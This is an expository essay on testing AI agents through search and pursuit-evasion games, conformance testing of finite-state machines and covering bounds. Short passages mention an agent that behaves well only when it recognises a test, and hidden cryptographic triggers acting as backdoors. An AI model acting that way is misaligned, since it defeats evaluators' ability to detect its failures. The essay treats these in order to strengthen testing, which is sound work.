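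Adler, Räcke and colleagues (2002), in *Randomized Pursuit-Evasion in Graphs*, studied a similar game between a hunter and a rabbit on a map with n junctions. In each round the hunter stays put or moves along one passage. In the harder version, the rabbit can jump to any junction. The hunter can still catch it in order n log d rounds on average, where d is the greatest distance between two junctions. No hunter can improve on this by more than a constant factor when the rabbit can jump.

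For a ring of n junctions, *The hunter and the rabbit* (2013) sketches a proof. The hunter picks a starting point and a speed at random and keeps walking. Let K be the number of rounds, out of n, in which hunter and rabbit are at the same junction, if the game carries on after they meet. The random starting point makes the average of K equal to 1. That alone doesn't make a meeting likely, because K could be zero nearly always and very large once in a while. The proof therefore uses the inequality

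P(K > 0) ≥ (E[K])² / E[K²].

After one meeting, the chance of another j rounds later is at most about 1/j, because the hunter's speed is random. Adding these chances up to n gives about ln n, so E[K²] is of order log n, and the hunter catches the rabbit within n rounds with probability at least of order 1/log n. If the hunter repeats the walk with fresh random choices, it catches the rabbit after about log n attempts on average. The rabbit's best strategy is to move so that a hunter who met it once would keep meeting it. The average number of meetings is fixed, so bunching them makes it less likely that there are any. Failures in a test campaign can also come in bunches, and then a campaign that produces one failure on average will usually produce none.

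The dark-room games also suggest a way to test an agent whose failures move. Guaranteed capture takes a great deal of testing when retraining can shift a failure from any setting to any other, but a tester who accepts a small chance of a miss needs much less. Unlike the hunter, the tester can jump to any setting, so each randomly chosen run of the delivery robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a single bad layout, wherever the latest adjustment has put it. This requires only that the adjustments don't depend on the draws still to come. About 30,000 runs then bring the chance of a miss down to 5%, with no regression tests. That figure applies only to a failure that was present in some layout throughout the campaign. If the last adjustment introduced a failure, only the runs after that adjustment could have found it.

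### Catching an evader that turns a corner

Seeing an evader is easier than catching one. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Klein and Suri (2012) asked how many searchers it takes to catch an evader that is as fast as they are, when they know where it is only while one of them can see it. The searchers and the evader take turns, each moving up to a fixed distance. Isler, Kannan and Khanna had earlier proved that two searchers moving at random can catch the evader in any building without holes. With planned routes instead of random ones, their method needs on the order of log n searchers.

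Klein and Suri found buildings without holes in which any planned search needs a team of order √(n/log n), far larger than an earlier proof allowed. They traced the contradiction to that proof's unstated assumption that each step is tiny compared with the building. The proof relied on each corner blocking the searcher's view of the evader at most once, which is wrong if one step can carry the evader past several corners.

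A simpler building in Klein's thesis shows the difficulty. Thousands of long side channels open off one corridor, and notches in the corridor wall hide from the searchers which channel the evader has entered. In one turn a player can reach any channel from any other, but can search no more than two. Suppose there are 10,000 channels and 49 searchers. Some stretch of 100 neighbouring channels has no searcher in it, and the evader moves into one of these channels. The searchers can check at most 98 channels in their turn, so an evader who knows their plan can pick one that they will skip. By this argument a planned search needs a team of order √n, and Klein proved that a team of that order is also enough in every building without holes.

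Klein and Suri rule out such buildings by requiring a *minimum feature size*, which means that the shortest walk between any two corners is at least as long as one step. If the evader slips out of sight within a step of a searcher, only one corner can lie between them, so the searcher knows which corner to turn. Under this condition, the number of searchers needed to catch the evader falls to the order that is enough to see it, which is log n for buildings without holes and √h + log n for buildings with them.

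In Klein's random strategy, a searcher who loses sight of the evader guesses which corner it went round. In a building with n corners, the guess is right with probability at least 1/n. By repeating the attempt, a team of fixed size can catch the evader with high probability in any building without holes, however small its details. Finding the evader is harder than catching it, since three searchers can catch it in any floor plan, with or without holes, if cameras always show them where it is.

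### Secret tests and the smallest failure

A published list of tests is like a fixed route. Suppose the tester has time to test 5,000 of the delivery robot's 10,000 layouts and announces which ones in advance. The robot's maker can then fix only the collisions on that list. If the one remaining bad layout is among the other 5,000, a tester who reuses the list every year will never find it. If the tester instead draws 5,000 distinct layouts at random after the maker hands over the robot, the chance of including the bad one is 1 in 2, even if the maker knows exactly how the draw works. If the tester makes a fresh draw for each of five campaigns and the robot doesn't change, the chance of missing the bad layout every time is 1 in 32.

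Developers who train a system on a public benchmark until its score is perfect, even without intending to cheat, have removed the failures the benchmark tests for but learned little about the rest. No pursuit-evasion theorem covers this case directly, since the failure isn't choosing where to hide, but the chance that randomly drawn tests find a failure is calculated the same way whether the developers avoided the tests on purpose or by accident.

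The draw has to stay secret until the system is frozen. Once developers have seen the results and adjusted the system, the draw is effectively a published list, and the next campaign needs new layouts. If a program generates the draw from a starting number, anyone with the program and that number can reconstruct it.

Secrecy does not help against an agent that can tell any test from real use. An evader in the building who sees the searcher coming is still stuck in its corridor, but such an agent can behave well in every setting the tester draws. The tester would have to make the tests indistinguishable from real use, which is a separate problem from choosing them well.

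Klein and Suri's correction also has a counterpart in testing. A test run tries only one setting, whereas a searcher sees a whole area at once. Where settings vary continuously, as with the race tracks in Uesato and colleagues' simulator, the region where an agent fails could be small enough to fall between the tests in any finite set, and a random draw would almost never hit it. Testers who claim to have covered the space are therefore assuming a minimum size for such regions, stated or not, and that size determines how many tests they need.

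Suppose the delivery robot's 100 table places lie in a row 10 cm apart, and so do the 100 chair places. The robot might hit the chair only when a table leg stands within a 2 cm strip midway between two of the table places. It would pass all 10,000 layouts and still crash in a real room. If the robot always behaves the same way in the same layout, passing all the tests proves that, within the rows tested, no collision region contains a square spanning 10 cm of table positions and 10 cm of chair positions.

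## Searching boxes and road networks for something that stays put

If an agent is frozen, resettable and deterministic, trying every setting will find any failure, so the tester mainly needs to know how long that will take. Isaacs's 1965 book describes a game that models this search. A hider picks a spot, a searcher picks a route that covers the whole space, and the score is the time until the searcher reaches the spot. Gal adapted the game to road networks in 1979.

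### Touring a road network in a random direction

In Gal's game, the searcher starts at a known junction and walks at constant speed, and the hider can be at any point on any road. Lidbetter (2015), in *On the Approximation Ratio of the Random Chinese Postman Tour*, describes a simple plan for the searcher. The searcher works out the shortest closed walk that covers every road, which mathematicians call a *Chinese postman tour*, and tosses a coin to decide which way round to walk it. Suppose the tour has length T and reaches the hider after a distance t in one direction. In the other direction it reaches the hider after at most T − t, so the average is at most

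½t + ½(T − t) = T/2,

wherever the hider is. Without the coin, a hider who knew the route could wait near its end.

No searcher can do much better. Let μ be the total length of the roads, and suppose the hider picks a point uniformly at random. A searcher who has walked a distance t has covered at most a share t/μ of the roads, so the average search takes at least μ/2. The tour is also never longer than 2μ, because a closed walk can always cover each road exactly twice. If V is the average search time when both sides play as well as possible, then

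μ/2 ≤ V ≤ T/2 ≤ μ.

A 10 km ring road is at the lower end. Its tour is 10 km long, and the searcher walks 5 km on average. A junction with ten dead-end roads of 1 km each has the same total length but is at the upper end. Its tour is 20 km long. A searcher who starts at the junction reaches the ends of the roads after 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 km, so a hider at the end of a randomly chosen road makes every searcher walk at least 10 km on average.

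*On the optimality of a simple strategy for searching graphs* (Gal, 2000) proves that touring in a random direction is the best plan if and only if the network is *weakly Eulerian*. *A new approach to Gal's theory of search games* (Alpern, 2011) describes such a network as a set of separate pieces connected in a tree-like way, where each piece has a closed walk that uses every road exactly once. *An Introduction to Search Games* (Lidbetter, 2022) shows a quick way to check this, which is to remove every road whose loss would disconnect the network and see whether an even number of roads meets at every remaining junction. Trees, rings, and rings joined by single roads are all weakly Eulerian.

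Two junctions joined by three roads of length 1 fail the check. The tour has to repeat one road, so half its length is 2. A searcher who picks unsearched roads at random needs at most 5/3 on average, and the best plan needs (4 + ln 2)/3, about 1.56. That plan is awkward to carry out because the searcher has to turn back at a random point partway along a road. Lidbetter proved in the 2015 paper that the coin toss has a worst-case average of at most 4/3 of the best possible on any network.

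All these averages assume that there is someone to find. A searcher who has walked half the tour and met nobody can't rule out a hider on the other half. To be sure that nobody is there, the searcher has to finish the tour, except for any last stretch that only leads back over searched roads. That takes 10 km on the ring and 19 km on the dead ends, and the coin toss doesn't shorten either distance.

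A tester's search works the same way when changing the setting takes longer than running the agent. Suppose the company tests its delivery robot in a real room, where staff push the table or the chair from one place to the next. The layouts form a 100-by-100 grid, and a closed route visits all of them in 10,000 one-place moves. If the tester picks the direction around the route at random, finding a single bad layout takes about 5,000 runs on average. If there is no bad layout, the tester always needs 10,000 runs.

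### Opening boxes that may hide what they contain

In a simulator, the tester can usually jump from any setting to any other, so the settings are like closed boxes with no distance between them. In the matching search game, a hider puts an object in one of n boxes, and a searcher opens boxes one at a time. Each time the searcher opens the right box, they see the object with probability q. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces this game to a 1963 paper by Bram.

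With q = 1, the searcher can arrange the boxes in a circle, start at a random one and go round. The right box is equally likely to come in any position from first to nth, so the search takes (n + 1)/2 looks on average. If the hider chooses a box at random, no order takes fewer looks on average.

With q below 1, the searcher keeps going round. Each round finds the object with probability q, so the probability that the successful round is number k is q(1 − q)^(k−1), and the average number of fruitless rounds before it is (1 − q)/q. Each of those costs n looks, and the successful round adds (n + 1)/2. The expected number of looks is therefore

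(n + 1)/2 + n(1 − q)/q.

Lidbetter's review gives n/q − (n − 1)/2, which is the same number, because n(1 − q)/q equals n/q − n. Again, no searcher can do better when the object is in a randomly chosen box. After a full round without success, every box is as likely to hold the object as it was at the start, so the problem is unchanged.

If one of 1,000 settings makes the agent fail every time, a tester who runs the settings in order finds the failure after 500.5 runs on average. If that setting causes a visible failure in only 1% of its runs, and the tester starts over after each full pass, the average rises to 99,500.5, because the tester misses the failure 99 times on average and each miss adds 1,000 runs. Drawing settings at random, with repeats allowed, takes 1,000 runs on average in the first case and 100,000 in the second. Going in order therefore halves the average number of runs when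 detection is certain, but saves only half a percent when the failure shows in 1% of runs.

Intermittent failures are common in AI agents. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, repeating each task five times under identical conditions. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of the tasks received scores in more than one band (pass, partial or fail). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes steadiness across repeats among its measures of reliability, as *outcome consistency*. But five repeats will usually miss a rare failure. An agent that fails a task 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five.

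### How many clean passes are enough

If no setting makes the agent fail, the tester has to decide when to stop searching. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (2014) gives the searcher a stopping rule for cases where the target may be missing, with some probability of wrongly declaring it absent. If a run always reveals a failure in the setting it tests, one pass of 1,000 runs is enough and the error is zero. If one agent in ten has a failure, a campaign takes 0.1 × 500.5 + 0.9 × 1,000, or about 950 runs on average. Stopping as soon as a failure is found therefore saves little when most agents have none.

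With a detection probability of 1%, k passes miss the failure with probability 0.99^k. This first drops below 5% at k = 299, or 299,000 runs, about three times the average needed to find the failure. Every further tenfold reduction takes about 229 more passes. The probability of a miss never reaches zero, because an agent that fails 1% of the time could produce any record of clean runs that a faultless agent produces, though it is less likely to. Lidbetter makes the related point that the average search time can be finite only if the searcher's plan provides for opening every box infinitely often.

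The number 299 also depends on knowing q. A failure that appears in one run in 1,000 has a 74% chance of escaping all 299 passes, and the tester can't tell from clean runs alone whether q is that low. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that when an agent passes every run of a task, the usual standard error estimate is zero, but this doesn't establish that its true success rate is exactly one. To bound the chance of a miss, a tester has to assume a minimum detection probability.

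Imperfect detection also weakens the earlier conclusion that a plan sure to find one failure finds them all. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 settings each fail in 1% of runs. After 299 passes through the settings, the tester has almost certainly seen at least one of the 20 fail, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of them has never failed in a test and would remain after the tester fixed every failure found.

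Some settings also take longer to run, or have failures that are harder to detect. Let t be the time one look takes in a box, p the current probability that the object is in that box, and q the probability that a look finds it if it is there. The best next look is in the box with the largest pq/t. Each failed look lowers p for that box, so another box eventually becomes the better choice. If a look finds an object that is present half the time in one box and 15 times in 16 in another, four looks in the first box have the same chance of missing it as one look in the second, since (1/2)^4 = 1/16. A hider who knows this rule will favour boxes that are slow to search and where a look is likely to miss the object.

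Clarkson and Lin (2023) note in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* that mathematicians have solved this game exactly in only a few cases, and they give an algorithm that approximates the solution as closely as computing power allows. They also prove that the average search takes at most the sum of t/q over all the boxes, where t is the time one look in a box takes and q is the chance that the look finds the target if it is there. For small q, reducing the chance of a miss to 5% in every box takes about 3/q looks in each, so the whole search takes about three times that sum.

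A tester may have a prediction about which boxes to try first, perhaps learned from earlier failures. *Search Games with Predictions* (Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou, 2024) shows that the tester must still keep returning to the other boxes, because any chance of searching only the predicted boxes forever makes the average search time infinite in the worst case.

### Covering a continuous space

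Milletarì and Kundu explain that more attempts at a benchmark's tasks let a tester measure an agent's success on those tasks as precisely as desired, but don't reduce the uncertainty about other tasks. When settings vary continuously, the tester therefore needs a minimum size for failure regions, as with the 10 cm gaps in the robot's layouts.

Suppose a setting consists of d numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that every failure region contains a ball of radius r, meaning that around some failing setting everything within distance r fails too. The tests are sure to hit every such region if no setting is farther than r from the nearest test. The tester can achieve this by dividing the space into small cubes with sides of length s and testing the centre of each. The farthest points of a cube are its corners, at a distance of s√d/2 from the centre. Setting this equal to r gives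 s = 2r/√d, so the number of tests is

(√d/(2r))^d,

with √d/(2r) rounded up to a whole number. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use the same formula for a box with sides of any length.

A cleverer arrangement can reduce the number, but only so far. Each test rules out a ball of radius r, and together these balls must fill the whole space, so the number of tests is at least one divided by the volume of such a ball. For r = 0.1 the two figures are:

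| Parameters | Tests in a grid | Fewest tests any arrangement could need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 3 | 729 | 239 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2,027 |
| 6 | 4.8 million | 194,000 |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 7.5 × 10^11 |

The race tracks of Uesato and colleagues have twelve parameters. At 1,000 simulated races a second, even the smaller number of races would take about 24 years. Halving r multiplies the number of grid points by about 2^d, or 4,096 for twelve parameters. Running a thousand times as many tests would shrink the radius of the smallest region they are sure to hit by only 44%.

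The shape of the regions also matters. If each one contains a cube with sides of 0.2, so that every parameter can vary by 0.1 in either direction independently of the others, testing five values of each parameter is enough. Twelve parameters then take 5^12, or about 244 million, tests, which is far fewer, but the number still grows exponentially with d.

### Where a minimum size could come from

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the agent came to failing, but many simulators can also report a safety margin, which does. Corso and colleagues describe two kinds. The *miss distance* is the smallest gap between the agent and another object during the run, and *robustness* is a score for how far the run stayed from breaking a formal rule. The margin is useful for certification if it can't change too fast as the setting changes. A *Lipschitz constant* L bounds this rate, so moving the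 setting by a distance x changes the margin by at most Lx.

Suppose the tester treats any margin of δ or less as a near miss. If a setting has a margin of zero or below, every setting within a distance r = δ/L of it has a margin of at most δ. Every failure, however small its region, is therefore surrounded by a ball of failures and near misses. If the tests cover the space at radius r and none is a near miss, there is no failure anywhere. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses the same step in its proofs to bound the worst value in the whole space by the worst value at the tested points plus L times the covering radius.

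This would catch the delivery robot that crashes only when a table leg is in a 2 cm strip between two tested places. Suppose moving the table by 1 cm changes the robot's smallest gap to the furniture by at most 2 cm. Each tested place is 4 cm from the strip, so with the chair in the same position, the robot would clear the furniture by at most 8 cm in both tests. If the smallest gap in every test is above 10 cm, no table position between the tested ones can cause a collision for any of the tested chair positions.

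Even with few parameters, such proofs can take many tests. Mulagaleti and Del Prete certified a controller for a simulated system with only two variables. With evenly spaced points, they would have needed 2.1 to 2.8 million, depending on how strict a condition they checked. They reduced this to between 112,000 and 274,000 by spacing the points more widely where the margin was larger.

### Why the bound is hard to establish for learned agents

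The proof requires a value of L that is certain to be large enough. To estimate L for the dynamics of a controlled system, Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest comparing many pairs of sampled points and taking the steepest change, but they acknowledge that this gives only a lower bound. A steeper change could occur between points that nobody sampled, so a certificate built on this estimate depends on the estimate being large enough.

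With white-box access, a tester can try to calculate L for the agent's neural network, but the exact calculation is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, that the difficulty also grows steeply with the number of inputs. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that the problem remains hard even for networks restricted to convex, bowl-shaped functions. Guaranteed upper bounds on L are easier to compute, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the methods that scale best often overestimate it. An overestimate keeps the proof valid but shrinks r. If the estimate is ten times too large, a search over twelve parameters needs about 10^12 times as many tests.

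A bound for the network covers only one decision, but an agent makes many in a row, and each one changes what it sees next. For their two-variable system, Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimated that a difference between two states can grow by a factor of at most about 1.43 in one step. Over 50 steps, that limit allows the difference to grow by a factor of about 60 million. They avoid this compounding by certifying a single-step condition that, if it holds throughout a safe region, keeps the system inside that region forever. This requires a description of the system's full state and a bound on how it changes between steps, which a tester with black-box access may not have.

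Sometimes the differences do grow like this. In a chaotic system, the gap between two runs that start almost identically grows at first in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a positive rate (*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, 2026). Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured λ for agents trained by three widely used methods on seven simulated control tasks. With no agent acting, small differences did not grow in any of the tasks. In the four hardest, which involve standing, walking and running, agents from all three methods made the system chaotic. When Young and Pugeault changed a walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees, its runs diverged after about 50 steps and ended with very different total rewards.

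Young and Pugeault measured rewards, not falls, so the experiment does not show how narrow the walker's failure regions are. But a safety margin calculated from runs that diverge so quickly is likely to be just as erratic, in which case no useful L exists. If the failure regions had a radius of 0.0005 degrees, covering a full circle of torso angles would take 360,000 tests before the tester varied anything else. They also added a penalty for diverging runs to one of the training methods, and the resulting agents were much less chaotic. This kind of training might make an agent's margin smooth enough for a finite set of tests to cover the space.

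## Testing a machine whose number of states is bounded

A Lipschitz constant lets a tester draw conclusions about settings that nobody tried. A limit on the number of internal states can do the same for a machine with memory. If the machine is also deterministic and resettable, a tester with only black-box access can prove it correct using a finite set of tests.

### Machines, specifications and conformance

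A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state and the latest input determine its output and its next state. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses the example of a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks the turnstile without any visible response. A push does nothing if the turnstile is locked, but otherwise lets one person through and locks it again.

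The tester has this description, called the specification, and a real turnstile with hidden workings. The real turnstile *conforms* if it gives the same outputs as the specification for every sequence of inputs. No finite set of tests can rule out every faulty machine, because if the longest test has N inputs, a machine could follow the specification for N inputs and deviate afterwards. The tester therefore has to make an assumption about the machine, usually that it has at most m states.

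### How three tests certify a turnstile

Moore posed the problem in 1956, and Vasilevskii and Chow independently found the standard solution in the 1970s. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes the two sets of input sequences that this solution uses, both derived from the specification. The first, a *state cover*, contains sequences that between them reach every state. For the turnstile, these are the empty sequence and a single coin. The second, a *characterisation set*, contains sequences whose outputs tell any two states apart. For the turnstile, one push is enough.

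Each test starts with a reset and uses a sequence from the state cover to reach a state. The tester then applies at most one further input, chosen freely, and finally a sequence from the characterisation set to identify the state the machine has reached. Some of the resulting sequences are just the beginnings of others, so the tester needs to run only three:

- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

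Suppose a turnstile with at most two states passes all three tests. A push has no effect at the start but works after a coin, so the machine is in a different state after the coin, and it has no others. A single push therefore shows which state the machine was in, and the last push in each test shows where the previous input led. Together, the tests cover both inputs in both states, so their eight inputs determine how the machine responds to every possible sequence.

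The proof fails if the machine could have a third state. A turnstile that remembers up to two coins passes all three tests, but after two coins it lets two people through where the specification allows one. The sequence coin, coin, push, push would expose it.

To allow for k extra states, the tester applies up to k + 1 free inputs in the middle of each test instead of at most one. If the specification has n states, the tests have distinguished n states of the real machine, so at most k remain unknown. The shortest route from the known states to any unknown state passes only through other unknown states, so it takes at most k inputs. One more input is needed to test each transition out of that state. For the turnstile with one extra state, six tests are enough, and they include the sequence that exposes the coin-counter.

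The turnstile needs 3 × 2^k tests, so each extra state doubles the number. In general, according to Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, the total length of the tests is at most of the order of

n² × m × d^(m−n+1),

where d is the number of different inputs. For a fixed number of extra states, the length grows only polynomially with the size of the specification, but each extra state multiplies it by about d.

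### A lock with a million codes

No method avoids this growth in the worst case. Peled and colleagues prove this with a combination lock, an example that goes back to Moore. Suppose a machine has seven states in a row and takes the digits 0 to 9 as inputs. A secret six-digit code leads from the first state to the last, where the machine freezes. Any wrong digit sends it back to the first state. Until it freezes, its responses are the same as those of a machine that never freezes.

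There are a million possible six-digit codes. If a tester declares such a machine sound after fewer than a million key presses, at least one code never appeared, because each key press completes at most one string of six consecutive digits. A lock with that code would have given the same responses, so the tester would have declared it sound too. Choosing each digit based on earlier responses doesn't help, because all the responses are the same.

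Trying every code, with a reset before each one, is sure to find the failure and takes at most six million key presses. Without resets, the tester can enter the right code and still miss the failure. If the code is 112345 and the tester enters 1112345, the third 1 sends the lock back to its first state, and the remaining digits do nothing.

Finding the lock's code is the box-searching game with a million boxes, so it takes about half a million attempts on average if the code is random. Someone who hides a trigger with cryptography is deliberately building a lock of this kind.

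Few machines are like this. Peled and colleagues also consider machines whose transitions and outputs are drawn at random. For almost all of them, a test whose length grows only polynomially will find an error if there is one. A tester who wants to be certain there is no error still needs a test whose length grows exponentially, because the machine might be one of the exceptions.

### Limiting how deep a fault can hide

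Vaandrager and Melse point out that a black-box tester usually can't reasonably assume there are only a few extra states, since each added yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. Five such variables could turn the turnstile's two states into 64, and allowing for those 62 extra states would take about 10^19 tests.

Another proposed assumption is that every state of the real machine is within k inputs of a state that the state cover reaches. This allows far more states. For example, researchers had learned a model of a server for TCP, an internet protocol, with 55 states and 13 inputs. For that model, with k = 2, the new assumption covers machines with up to 9,309 states, compared with 57 under the old one.

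Vaandrager and Melse prove that the Vasilevskii-Chow tests already detect every fault in this larger class. Some methods that use fewer tests miss some of these faults. For a turnstile with at most one extra state, one such method produces five tests instead of six. A faulty turnstile with five states, all within one input of the state cover, passes those five tests but fails coin, push, coin, push, which is one of the six.

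The new assumption limits how deep a fault can be, so it still excludes a six-digit lock unless k is large. How often real faults satisfy it for small k is an open question. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments on a train-speed monitor and an airbag controller in which tests of the Vasilevskii-Chow type found clearly more planted bugs than random testing, even when the faulty machines had more states than the tests allowed for.

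### Testing as a game

*Testing, Optimization, and Games* (Yannakakis, 2004) describes testing as a game between the tester and the system. The system player first chooses the hidden machine from a set of possible ones. The tester then chooses inputs, sees the outputs, and wins by giving the right verdict at the end. If the machine is nondeterministic, the system player also chooses among the machine's possible responses to each input.

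A winning strategy gives the right verdict whatever the system player does. It therefore finds any fault that exists, which corresponds to guaranteed capture in pursuit-evasion. The Vasilevskii-Chow tests are a winning strategy when the system player must choose a deterministic machine with at most m states.

The tester can't see which state the machine is in, so, as in the search of a building, it has to work with an information state, which here is the set of machines and states that fit the outputs so far. This makes it hard even to decide whether the tester can win. If the tester has to fix all the inputs in advance, Yannakakis gives the problem as PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the tester can react to outputs, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the computing time must grow exponentially in the worst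 case.

A real machine usually doesn't deliberately hide its faults. In *Play to Test*, Blass, Gurevich and colleagues (2005) treat it as indifferent nature, which picks responses at random with known probabilities, so the tester can calculate the strategy that reaches a goal at the lowest average cost. They acknowledge that testers usually don't know the probabilities and have to estimate them by experiment. If responses are random and the machine can be reset reliably, the tester can make the chance of missing a fault as small as they like by repeating the right input sequence. If an opponent chose the responses, the fault might never show, however often the tester repeated the sequence.

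*Tester versus Bug* (van den Bos and Stoelinga, 2018) turns a specification into a game in which the tester and the system under test propose moves at the same time. Test cases correspond one-to-one with the tester strategies that eventually stop and depend only on what the tester has observed. Any algorithm that finds strategies for such games can therefore generate tests.

The game needs a rule for when the tester and the machine act at the same time, such as when a user presses "quit" just as a music player starts the next song. The rule can always give priority to the tester's input, always give priority to the machine's output, or let either happen. In the last case, it may also guarantee that the input gets through after finitely many attempts. If the tester's goal is to reach a particular state, that guarantee is as good as priority. Without it, the tester can be sure of reaching only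 the states it could reach if the machine always had priority. Van den Bos and Stoelinga add that strategies against a hostile system are too pessimistic for most real systems.

### Covering as much as possible against an uncooperative system

A tester might aim only to visit as much of the specification as possible. In *The Complexity of Coverage*, Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Majumdar (2008) sort the specification's states into labelled groups and ask how many groups the tester can be sure to visit. This kind of coverage is weaker than ruling out failures, because one visit to a group gives little information about its other states.

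Suppose a building has a hall and ten rooms, each joined to the hall by a corridor. In each run, the tester names a corridor and the system chooses which end of it to visit. If the system always chooses the hall, the tester never sees any of the rooms. In general, the system can limit the tester to seeing the smallest set of places that includes at least one end of every corridor. Finding that set is a well-known hard problem.

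Chatterjee and colleagues show how the difficulty of deciding whether the tester can reach a given number of groups depends on the system:

| System | Tester can always force a reset | No guaranteed reset |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Makes its own choices | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. If the tester sees only part of the system's state, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete. The difficulty comes mostly from the number of groups, since the computing time is proportional to the size of the game when that number is fixed.

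*Pessimistic Testing* (Cohen, 2018) uses the same kind of game to decide when to stop testing. The tester follows a strategy that is sure to reach a new state eventually and stops as soon as the system could avoid new states forever. Cohen applied it to the Microsoft Hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one computer, in tests with more than 100,000 states. Stopping then doesn't certify the unvisited states, which the system might still enter in real use.

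When several tests run in parallel, the tester has to decide how to divide the work. *Coverage Games* (Kupferman and Shenwald, 2026) studies a game in which one player, the coverer, controls several robots or processes that must together meet a list of objectives, such as visiting each of several areas again and again. A second player, the disruptor, controls some of the moves and treats all the processes alike. In one example, two processes have to cover red, green and yellow. The disruptor can send both to a place where a single process can cover red and green but not yellow as well, or to a place where a single process can cover green and yellow but not red as well. The coverer can win by dividing the colours after seeing where the processes have been sent, but any division made in advance fails in at least one of the two places.

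Kupferman and Shenwald prove that deciding whether the coverer can win is PSPACE-complete but takes only polynomial time when the number of objectives is fixed. In some games, neither side has a winning strategy, so a proof that no plan guarantees full coverage doesn't show that the system has a single way of behaving that defeats every plan.

Planning the tests is hard even for machines without memory. *Complexity of adaptive testing in scenarios defined extensionally* (Rodríguez, Rubio and Rubio, 2026) assumes that the tester has a complete list of the ways the system might behave. Its example is a rover that should turn to avoid a near obstacle and brake for a far one. At an intermediate distance it may do either, but not both at once. The tester lists 13 possible programs, three of them correct, and can place an obstacle at any of the three distances.

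Two tests are always enough if the tester starts with an obstacle at intermediate distance. If the rover neither turns nor brakes, or does both, it is faulty. If it only turns, the tester tries a far obstacle next, and if it only brakes, a near one. Starting with a near or far obstacle can take three tests. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given number of tests is enough is NP-complete for deterministic systems and PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic ones.

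They also change one faulty program so that no strategy works. The original always turns, but the altered one sometimes brakes for a far obstacle. If it happens to brake in every test of a far obstacle, its record matches a correct program's, however long the tester continues.

### Checking one requirement of an unknown machine

Often the tester has only a requirement, such as "the machine never freezes", and no full specification. Peled and colleagues devised *black-box checking* for this case. A learning algorithm builds a model of the machine from its responses, and a model checker looks for a way the model could break the requirement. If it finds one, the tester tries it on the real machine. Either the machine also breaks the requirement, or the model is wrong and the learning algorithm corrects it. If the model meets the requirement, the tester uses the Vasilevskii-Chow method to look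 for differences between the model and the machine. The learning algorithm uses any difference to improve the model, and the process starts again.

If the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states, the process ends with proof that the machine meets the requirement or with an example of it failing. Peled and colleagues show what a search that finds no failure proves when the tester knows no limit and the requirement is one that a machine can break in finitely many steps, such as never freezing. Either the machine meets the requirement, or both the machine and its shortest failing sequence are larger than a size that depends on how long the tester has searched. Finding no failure this way therefore limits how simple an undiscovered failure can be, whereas finding none in random testing limits how often failures happen in normal use.

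The method is also a good way to find bugs. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested it on simulations of 77 models learned from real communication protocols and controllers. Where the algorithm could learn the full model, checking every intermediate model found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when checking only the final one. On hard industrial benchmarks, where full learning was not always possible, it still found 94% of the violations. Pellen and colleagues say the method's main purpose is to find bugs quickly, because certainty about a learned model requires strong and typically unrealistic assumptions, such as a limit on the number of states.

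### What could replace the limit for an AI agent

The limit on the number of states has to come from knowledge of how the machine works, because testing can't establish it. A machine can use extra states to count its inputs and deviate only after more inputs than the longest test contains, so it passes every test.

An agent that runs on a computer with fixed memory has finitely many states, but usually far too many for the limit to be useful. A notebook with 100 yes-or-no entries has 2^100 possible contents, about 10^30. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 could receive 10^5,000 different texts. Tools add files, websites and databases, which the tester may be unable to reset. The relevant number of states can be much smaller, because a large system may be equivalent to a small machine with respect to one requirement, as Peled and colleagues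 note. But again, a record of tests without failures is not enough to establish that equivalence.

One substitute is a map of the agent's observed behaviour. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that builds such a map by chatting with an agent, then generates tests for the limits and rules at each point on the map. For an airline's customer-service agent, it found 46 activities, such as steps in booking or cancelling a flight, and 54 transitions between them. The map gives the tester a systematic list of places to look. However, two conversations that reach the same activity may leave the agent with different memories, and the map doesn't limit how many different memories are possible.

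The Vasilevskii-Chow method also assumes that the machine is deterministic, but language-model agents often respond differently to the same input. Kocsis and colleagues extend the method to nondeterministic machines. A test in their framework establishes whether any of a machine's possible runs accepts a sequence, but running an agent once shows only one of its possible runs. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) makes tests reproducible by replacing the language model's answers with fixed ones. This might let a tester certify the program around the model for the answers tried, but it doesn't show what the model itself would answer.

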